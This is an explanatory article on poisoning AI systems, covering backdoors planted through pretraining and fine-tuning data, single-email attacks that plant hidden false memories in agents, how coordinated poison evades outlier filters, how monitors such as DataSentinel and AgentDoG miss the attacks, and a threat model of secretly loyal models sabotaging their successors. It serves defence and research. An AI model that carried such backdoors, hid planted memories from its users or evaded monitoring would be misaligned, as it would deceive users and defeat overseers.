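# Detecting and preventing poisoned training data and poisoned memory in AI systems

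## How poisoning works and where it can be stopped

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI system through the material that shapes its behaviour. In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters examples in the data a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false claim or an instruction into the notes that an AI agent keeps and rereads in later sessions. The attacker may need only a web page or a message, without access to anyone's computers, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web and agents read their users' email.

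### Models, checkpoints and agent memory

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The developer periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. Post-training then uses smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the wanted behaviour, such as good answers to questions or refusals of harmful requests, and developers often add stages that reward the model for better responses.

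Poison can enter at any of these stages. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, cites earlier work showing that manipulating widely collected sources such as Wikipedia is practical and cheap. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route less. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes post-training as both a defence and a target, because the examples that teach a model to refuse can also teach it exceptions.

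An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read mail, edit files or run commands. Using the model does not change its parameters, so anything the agent retains between sessions is kept in a separate memory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, describe the usual design. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its memory in plain text files, while other agents use a searchable database. For each task, the software assembles the model's input from the user's message, parts of the memory and tool results. The model may then edit the memory on its own judgement, and later tasks use the edited version. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which material enters an agent's memory and warn that a single hostile entry can influence the agent for a long time.

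The main difference for a defender is that poisoned memory is easier to inspect than a poisoned model. A false memory is usually an entry that somebody could read and delete, but a poisoned training example leaves a small change spread across the model's parameters, where nobody can simply look it up.

### What attackers aim at

Some attacks make a model worse at everything or at a whole class of tasks. Ordinary quality tests have a fair chance of detecting this. Other attacks change the model's behaviour only on inputs chosen in advance, such as questions about one company or person. Souly and colleagues mention one such case, in which Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) made a model learn set responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data.

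A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an odd phrase that the attacker adds to an otherwise normal request, or something that turns up in ordinary use. Standard tests rarely contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all. A "denial-of-service" backdoor makes a model produce gibberish when the trigger is present. This resembles a degraded model, but the model otherwise works normally, so for defence it counts as a backdoor.

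Poisoned memories can also lie dormant. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) used a single untrusted input, such as an email, to plant a memory that was triggered only when the user later raised a sensitive topic.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Because larger models train on more text, that percentage soon amounts to more poisoned text than an attacker could plausibly supply, so the threat seems to shrink as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work instead.

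The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total. The poisoned documents were designed to plant the gibberish backdoor. To measure its effect, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

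The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor.

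Many early checkpoints show no backdoor although the model has already trained on poison, which matters for anyone hoping to fall back on one. In charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, the effect of 500 poisoned documents stayed near zero for the first fifth or quarter of training and then rose steeply. With 250 documents it appeared later, somewhere between 45% and 75% of the way through, depending on the model. If those 250 documents lie at random positions, the first comes, on average, within the first 0.5% of training.

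Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but to comply when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples that the attack needed. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. For the Llama runs the researchers fitted the curve

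ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so the curve describes these runs and is no general law.

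Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but slowly. In Pythia, an open family of models, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How fast the backdoor's success rate fell depended on how they had spread the poison. In a separate run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took a multiple of the training needed for the last one. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which makes a tester less likely to find the backdoor by chance. Clean fine-tuning worked better. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

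These were simple backdoors in models that are small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, but they ran small simulations of it by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost removed the backdoor from Pythia and cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, the corrective examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. Real safety training has the same advantage against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but not against behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

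A newer experiment is less reassuring, because it shows that clean post-training alone cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into command-line agents with entirely clean post-training. The backdoor barely showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, but it emerged during fine-tuning and survived the later stages. In the largest model, 92.7% of prompts with the more effective trigger led the finished agent to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10.5% for another trigger. These rates would be lower for a single attempt, and the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 240 times the tokens in Souly's 250 documents. At 0.0005%, which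 is close to Souly's quantity, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the lower poisoning rates.

### A false memory from one email

Zhang and colleagues tested a memory attack they call MemGhost, in which the attacker sends one email and never learns what happens to it. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its visible replies, and behaved differently because of the memory in a later session. The researchers ran a real mail server and placed one hostile message among ordinary ones. Their 56 test cases included false facts and false preferences, and posed risks in areas such as health, money and computer security.

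The whole chain succeeded more often when the user saw less of the agent's work. Personal agents often work in the background. A timer starts the agent, which checks the inbox and notifies the user only if something meets a set condition. In this mode, the success rate was 87.5% on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent the researchers built around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check and got a visible reply, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

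MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of the cases with a visible reply, but the full attack succeeded in only 21.4% because the model's internal reasoning leaked into its answers and revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks may become harder to notice as agents learn to keep such reasoning out of their replies.

In another test, a simulated suspicious user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, this cut the attack's full success rate to 1.8%, or one case in 56, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Asking exposed most of the attacks but did not stop them, and someone would still have had to find and delete the entry. On the Sonnet 4.6 agent, the attack still fully succeeded in 23.2% of cases when the user asked the same question.

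These rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory. While building the test set, the researchers inserted 200 candidate memories directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that produced the intended behaviour. The 56 test cases come from those 108, so each was already known to work once stored, at least on that agent. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter, and did not follow the memories through weeks of use.

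The harm can be mundane. In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

### From entry to repair

Both cases pass through the same stages, though the defender's options differ from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Training data | Agent memory | Where defences act |
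|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Poisoned documents reach the collected text | The email reaches the inbox | Control of sources |
| Admission | The developer includes them in the training set | The agent writes the false memory | Screening; rules on what the agent may store |
| Effect | Training changes the parameters | The memory becomes part of what the agent reads | Training methods that limit the influence of a few examples; limits on what a memory may authorise |
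| Trigger | A prompt contains the trigger | The user raises the relevant subject | Checks on inputs and on retrieved memories |
| Harm | Gibberish, a harmful answer or a hostile command | Bad advice or a misdirected message | Rules on actions |
| Discovery | A test, an audit or a user reveals the backdoor | An audit or a user reveals the entry | Detection |
| Repair | The developer restores or corrects the model | The user or operator restores or corrects the memory | Rollback; selective repair |

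Prevention means any measure that acts before poison changes what the system does. Screening, for example, inspects data or memories before they are admitted, but it catches only the poison that the inspector can recognise. Other measures don't depend on recognising poison. A developer can train a model in a way that limits the influence of any small group of examples, and an agent's software can reject a stored note as authorisation for a payment. Prevention can therefore still work after poison has entered an agent's memory, as long as it acts before the harmful action.

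Detection means finding poison, or its effects, after it has entered the model or the memory. A backdoor or poisoned memory is hard to notice while it is dormant, but dormancy also gives defenders time to find it before the trigger appears and it does any damage.

The affected window runs from when the poison enters the system to when it is discovered. Anything the system produced in that time may be compromised, including later checkpoints, models fine-tuned from them, messages the agent sent and new memories it derived from the false one. Rollback restores a checkpoint or memory snapshot saved before the poison entered, but loses the legitimate training or work done since. Selective repair removes only the poison and what was derived from it, but requires provenance, a record of where each example or memory came from and what went into it.

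Anthropic argues that training-data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the finished model. This holds if the developer keeps the data and inspects it. Defenders have less of this advantage with agent memory, because the agent may save a new entry on any run, often with no one watching. Zhang and colleagues also assume, plausibly, that users do not routinely read their agents' memory files.

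### Three kinds of assurance

Most claims for a defence rest on its measured success rate in test attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the MemGhost attack against DataSentinel, a detector that inspects incoming text, which missed 91.59% of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, a monitor that reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.46% of MemGhost attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.38% on the agent built with Anthropic's software. A measured rate applies only to the attacks, models and settings tested, and an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, may do far better.

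A certificate is a proof that an output or a loss stays within a stated bound for every attack within a stated poisoning budget. The budget is the number or share of examples that the attacker may control. Souly's results suggest interpreting these budgets as numbers of documents as well as percentages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that the field has no reliable certificates that a safety-trained model stays safe after later fine-tuning or compression.

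The remaining kind of assurance is a rule that the system enforces regardless of the content. For example, ordinary software outside the model could block every memory derived from an email until the user approves it. The email's wording then makes no difference, because no model has to recognise it as hostile. An instruction in the agent's prompt to distrust emails does not provide this assurance, because the model may fail to follow it, and only testing can show how often. Zhang and colleagues call for enforceable controls, including user confirmation for sensitive entries and labels that record where each entry came from.

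Such a rule guarantees only that its own condition is met. Email authentication, for example, checks whether a message is authorised to use the domain it claims to come from. Messages from a hijacked account or from a domain the attacker owns pass that check. User confirmation has a similar gap, because a person may well approve a false but plausible new address for a colleague.

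## Keeping poisoned examples out of the training set

Before the expensive work of training starts, a developer can control where the data comes from, filter out suspicious examples, or rewrite every example in the hope of removing any poison.

### Checking that the data has not changed

For many large web datasets, the maintainer publishes only an index, a list of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pages or pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit this arrangement. Whoever controls an address can change its content after the index is published, so a developer may download something different from what the maintainer saw. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. An attacker can gain control of an address by buying an expired domain name. Most indexes remain unchanged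 long after publication, even when a significant part of the content has gone stale.

An integrity hash closes this gap. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. If the maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, the developer's software can recompute it after the download and discard any file whose hash does not match. Carlini and colleagues found that very few datasets, and no modern ones, offered such a check in 2023. But a harmless edit to a page also changes its hash, so the developer loses some clean data too.

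A matching hash shows only that the content is what the maintainer recorded. Some datasets are built from snapshots of websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and an attacker can sometimes predict exactly when a page's snapshot will be taken. The attacker changes the page shortly beforehand, and the snapshot keeps the change even if volunteer editors undo it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. A hash of that snapshot would match the poisoned version, so the maintainer would have to act earlier, for instance by making the timing unpredictable or by giving editors time to correct a page before its content enters the dataset.

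### Recording everything that enters training

Hashes on a public dataset offer no protection against an employee or intruder who adds examples inside the company. To address this, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way. In a tamper-proof log, software records every piece of data before it is used in training, and nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed. Any added examples then either appear in the log, where filters and auditors can inspect them, or are missing from it. To catch the missing ones, the company must also check that the training run used exactly the data in the log.

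The log does not prevent poisoning by material that was already public when the developer collected it. The developer's own software downloaded the page normally, and the log correctly records where and when. The 250 documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would have had valid entries. A log is still useful against such poison, because the developer can keep the data and search it when an audit of the finished model reveals something odd.

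Restricting access makes filters and logs harder to defeat. An attacker who can run the company's filter can revise the poison until it passes, so Forethought suggests limiting who knows the filter's details. It also warns that someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to produce harmless-looking data that pushes the model in a chosen direction. A company could respond by checking the provenance of data generated during training before admitting it.

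### Forethought's research agenda

Forethought's research note is about secret loyalties, a more dangerous outcome of poisoning than a model that produces gibberish. A secretly loyal model has a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Forethought argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then tamper with the development of its successors and pass the loyalty on. The loyalty might operate all the time or only after a password. Poisoning could also create a password that removes the model's safety restrictions, which Forethought considers much less worrying in itself but perhaps harder to defend against.

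The agenda describes three situations, according to how well the company has secured its systems.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can swap a widely deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company logs all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested share of new research effort | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

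The note's author suspected in January 2026 that frontier AI companies were in the situation of Plan C. An attacker in that situation has little reason to poison anything, because replacing the deployed model with a disloyal one is probably easier. Better machine-learning techniques cannot fix this, so researchers can only demonstrate the danger and press companies to improve their security.

Plan B gets the largest share because companies are most likely to be in that position if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Defenders would then have to find a backdoor in the finished model without a reliable record of what went into it. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end and regards it as a stopgap while companies build the log. Plan A gives the defender a strong advantage. The author thinks companies are more likely than not to have adopted it by the time the risk is serious,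 partly because capable AI systems could speed up the engineering.

For the research itself, Forethought proposes a contest between a red team, which tries to poison a model undetected, and a blue team, which defends it. It runs roughly as follows under Plan A:

1. The blue team sets up the best available data filters and model audits, then stops changing them.
2. The red team looks for the most harmful poisoning that these defences miss.
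3. If it fails, it gets more power. It may insert large amounts of data at any point in training, test its poison against the frozen defences, or examine the model's internals partway through.
4. Once an attack succeeds, the red team freezes it and the blue team improves its defences.
5. If the blue team cannot win reliably, it gets additional security measures in small steps until it can.

A company would learn from the last step which security measures it needs. The blue team could learn to stop only the attacks it faces, so its defences should also work against new ones, according to the note.

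The author gives three reasons for starting this work before models are capable enough for such an attack to be catastrophic. The most important is that good defensive techniques take many rounds of testing. Research could also show when the attacks become feasible. In January 2026, the author thought audits that only question a model would probably catch a secret loyalty, but that this could change as models get better at hiding things. Finally, companies need to know early whether they must record all their training data, because the infrastructure takes time to build. Forethought presents all this as a rough note without experiments of its own, and the percentages are one author's judgement.

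### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) explicitly covers data poisoning in high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. The article does not prescribe a method or set a level of protection.

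In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published more detailed guidance, *AI Data Security*, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance advises organisations to use reliable sources, track the provenance of their data, use hashes to verify that data has not changed, authenticate revisions with digital signatures, and control who has access. These measures mostly protect against tampering. A company could follow the advice on hashes and signatures and still train on a web page that was already poisoned when it was first published.

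### How good a filter has to be

A filter screens the content of each example. Its recall is the share of poisoned examples that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it discards by mistake. If an attacker plants N documents and the filter has recall r, then

N(1 − r)

poisoned documents remain. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A filter with 60% recall would cut 250 documents to 100. If the attacker plants 1,000 documents, however, the filter needs 90% recall to get down to the same number, and against 10,000 documents it needs 99%. Extra copies of a web page are cheap, so the attacker can often raise N more easily than the developer can raise r. Nor is 100 a safe number in general. It is only the number at which one simple backdoor failed in one set of models.

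A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% also discards 100,000 of every 100 million clean documents. A developer can easily do without those documents, but they make the discarded pile nearly useless as evidence of an attack. If the filter caught 150 of the 250 planted documents, only about one in 670 flagged documents would be poisoned.

The calculation also assumes that recall will be the same in practice as in testing, but recall may be close to zero against an adaptive attack.

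### How outlier filters work

Most of the older filters are based on the idea that effective poison should look unusual, because poison that looks just like the clean data should not change the model much. The software represents each example as a list of numbers, such as word counts or pixel values, so that it can measure the distance between examples. The developer then removes the outliers.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions of this idea on classifiers that sort examples into two classes, for instance spam and ordinary email:

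- The L2 filter removes points that are far from the average of their class, called the centroid.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two centroids, on the theory that this direction matters most to the classifier.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that the model fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data varies and removes points that lie far outside them.
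- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their closest neighbours.

Two well-known filters, both from 2018, look for outliers in a neural network's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each input. Suppose an attacker adds a red square to some pictures of horses and labels them "dog". A network trained on these pictures learns to associate the square with the label, so its activations for them may differ from its activations for real dogs. In activation clustering, the developer divides the activations within each class into groups and looks for a group that stands apart, often a small one. Spectral signatures, the other method, finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most and gives each example x the score

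score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

where h(x) stands for the activations of the example and h̄ for their average over the class. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

Both methods require a network that has already been trained on the suspect data. Training twice is practical for a small image classifier, but it would roughly double the compute needed to pretrain a large language model unless a smaller model could be used for the first run. Web text also doesn't come sorted into the classes these methods rely on. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out a more basic weakness of all these filters. They assume that poison lies far from clean data in the space where the filter measures distance, so attacks that place it closer can break them.

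### A limit on the damage, and its conditions

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out a certificate for outlier filters, in the form of an upper limit on the model's loss. The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. The filter admits only examples in a permitted region F, and the defender trains a model on what remains. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on an example with input x and correct label y. The bound is then

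worst-case test loss ≲ min over θ of [ (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean examples + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in F ]

The first term in the brackets is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the amount of poison multiplied by the loss at the most damaging point the filter would admit. A stricter filter makes F smaller and so reduces the second term.

Loss is never negative, so the model's loss on the clean data cannot exceed its total loss on the clean data and the surviving poison. Training minimises this total, so the defender's model does at least as well on the combined data as any other model θ. An attacker can raise the total loss of a fixed θ the most by putting all the poison at the permitted point where its loss is highest.

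The sign ≲ marks an approximate bound, which assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data and that removing the clean outliers has little effect on the model. The loss function must also be convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck in a bad solution when a better one exists. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition but neural networks do not, and Steinhardt and colleagues state that their upper bounds would not hold for non-convex losses. Because the calculation needs clean data, they recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. The bound also covers only average loss on normal inputs, so a model could satisfy it and still contain a backdoor that does not affect those inputs.

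Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an ideal filter that knew the true centroids. Results varied greatly between datasets. On pictures of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and on pictures of dogs and fish, none of their attacks pushed the error rate above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so there were many more ways to build a damaging example that the filter would accept.

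A real defender has to calculate the centroids from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the two image datasets remained provably resilient. With 30%, the poison shifted the centroids enough for the filter to admit examples it should have rejected, and the error on the handwritten digits rose to 40%.

### How coordinated poison passes the filters

A year later, Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past outlier filters. They allowed the attacker to add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, while each filter removed 5% of the examples in every class. The attacks still raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%.

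These filters assess each point by comparing it with the rest of the data, including the other poisoned points, and the attacks exploited this. A poisoned point passes the nearest-neighbour filter if it lies close to several others. A tight cluster can also shift the main directions of the data towards itself, which weakens the SVD filter, or cause the model to fit it well, which weakens the loss filter. The centroid filters are harder to evade with so little poison. Koh and colleagues attacked them by using optimisation to search for the most damaging points within the permitted region.

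Koh and colleagues proved that clustering poisoned points need not make them less effective. For two common linear classifiers and a fixed, convex permitted region, an attacker can achieve anything possible with a given number of scattered points by placing the same number at just two locations, one for each class. Removing exact duplicates does not solve the problem, because the attacker can add small random differences between the points while keeping them clustered.

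The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. The researchers also tested each filter separately, so the results do not show how the attack would fare against several at once. A person reading the poisoned "emails" might have noticed something wrong, because the attack only had to produce plausible word counts, not grammatical sentences. Even so, the experiments contradict the filters' assumption that effective poison will be an outlier.

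### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature, even in principle.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the correct label "cat". A classifier trained on the altered collection became more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. The hat therefore worked as a trigger, even though every altered picture was a more or less plausible picture of a cat with the right label. In a second example, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", because of how that class happens to look in the collection.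 The ball worked like a planted trigger, although no attacker was involved.

Every backdoor filter depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how an attacker can violate the usual ones. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network, but an adaptive attack can prevent this. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular form, which is not true of a trigger such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, but an attacker can build correctly labelled poison that does.

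Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, namely that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. A strong feature is one that the model learns quickly from each additional example. To illustrate the measure, they put a red square on 1% of a set of small images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. Their practical detection method uses a cheaper approximation, and they report that it worked against a range of standard attacks.

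They defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. This argument is sound if the aim is to find whatever makes the model easiest to manipulate. It is less convincing for a developer looking for sabotage, because an attacker may settle for a moderately strong backdoor, and the strongest feature in a dataset may be legitimate. The planted hat differs from the natural tennis ball in who put it there and why. The pictures do not contain that information, but a provenance record might.

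### Rewriting every example

A developer who cannot tell which examples are poisoned can instead change all of them. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training. For each example, their software retrieved the most similar examples from a harmless collection and gave them to the rewriting model, along with the original and an instruction to produce a safe version. They call the method open-book benign rewriting because the model can draw on the harmless examples as well as what it learned in training.

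The tests of rewriting used five existing backdoor attacks on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced this to 30.7%, rewriting with a safety instruction alone to 40.2%, and simple paraphrasing to 41.0%. CleanGen, a defence that checks a finished model's output as it is generated, reduced it to 49.0%. In one timing test, training and testing took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 33.7 minutes with CleanGen.

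Rewriting did little harm to the clean data. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote an ordinary instruction dataset, trained the four models on it and ran seven standard benchmarks. With open-book rewriting, no model's average score fell. This is encouraging for small fine-tuning sets, but rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more compute, because a second model would have to generate about as much text as the corpus contains.

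The researchers also tested poison without a trigger. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of which taught general compliance with harmful requests, and then measured the attack's success on a standard set of 323 such requests.

| Model | Before poisoning | Poisoned, no defence | Simple paraphrase | Open-book rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
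| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing had no effect on the two Llama models, because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful. Open-book rewriting more than halved the damage for every model and brought one Qwen model almost back to its level before the poisoning. But the larger Llama model still complied with a third of the harmful requests, compared with about one in fifty before the poisoning.

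Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their model of how rewriting works, that harmless examples make a safe rewrite more likely than an instruction alone does. The proof puts no limit on how often either method fails. All the attacks they used taught the model something recognisably harmful, so the rewriting model had something to remove.

### Poison with nothing visible to remove

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the poisoned text appears harmless. The attack extends earlier work on subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a preference from another through unrelated data. In the best-known case, a model came to like owls after training on strings of numbers produced by an owl-loving model. That effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it was of limited use to an attacker.

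In Phantom Transfer, a "teacher" model with a hidden instruction to admire some person, country or religion gave short answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned or hinted at the subject, then fine-tuned other models on the rest, which included answers such as "59°" to a question about converting temperatures. The trained models still tended to name the subject when asked about their favourite president, country or religion. The effect also transferred between model families, for example from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although its strength was hard to predict.

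Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences. One was a baseline that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included word-frequency filters, activation clustering, spectral signatures, paraphrasing every answer, and a language model acting as judge. In the most favourable version, the judge had a full description of the attack and its subject. The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have. The table gives the share of about 50 questions that GPT-4.1 Mini answered with the attacker's subject.

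| Subject | Random removal | Fully informed judge | Paraphrase | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Models trained on clean data scored near zero, so the attack survived, except that the classifier stopped the Stalin version. However, calling the reductions from paraphrasing marginal understates them for this model, since paraphrasing cut the Reagan effect by more than two thirds. Paraphrasing made less difference on the full GPT-4.1, where the effect fell from 80% to 60%.

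The filters failed because they missed most of the poisoned examples. The fully informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of them, and the word-frequency filters did no better. Both kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in an ordinary backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. Draganov and colleagues adapted activation clustering and spectral signatures by measuring the text with a separate, general-purpose model, so these results do not show how well the original methods would work on the poisoned model's own activations.

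The filters' task was even harder because, unless the paper states otherwise, the test datasets consisted entirely of poison. A filter that removed only part of such a dataset would leave a smaller one that was still 100% poisoned. The attack's success depended on the share of poison and not on the number of poisoned examples, unlike the success of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the filter calculation above does not apply here. To reduce the share, a filter must remove a larger proportion of the poison than of the clean data, but these filters flagged roughly similar proportions of both.

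Because Phantom Transfer depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, fewer attackers could plausibly use it. A contractor who supplies most of a fine-tuning dataset could, as could anyone who tampers with the model that generates a company's synthetic training data, but somebody who controls a few hundred web pages could not use it against a large pretraining corpus. The harm shown so far is also mild. The researchers tested preferences for particular subjects and did not attempt other objectives, such as making a model write worse code. They did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poison.

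A dataset that was half poison and half clean did produce a backdoored version. The models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and this behaviour persisted despite both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing.

Audits of the finished models did somewhat better than the filters. The researchers asked the models directly about their loyalties and favourite things, and another model judged the answers. For poisoned models without a trigger, the judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation, but it often could not identify what, and it reached the same conclusion in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. When the poisoned models had a backdoor, direct questions led the judge to conclude that something was wrong in 80% of evaluations of Gemma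 3, but in 20% or fewer for the other three models, compared with 10% for the clean one. No evaluation by direct questioning identified Reagan or Catholicism.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits of the model with provenance records and checks on the dataset as a whole. Provenance records address this attack more directly than any inspection of the text, because the poisoning came from the teacher's hidden instruction. A record of which model wrote each answer, and under what instructions, would reveal it. But an attacker who supplies the data also writes that record, so the developer would need to generate the data itself or independently verify how it was made.

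## Training methods that limit what a few bad examples can do

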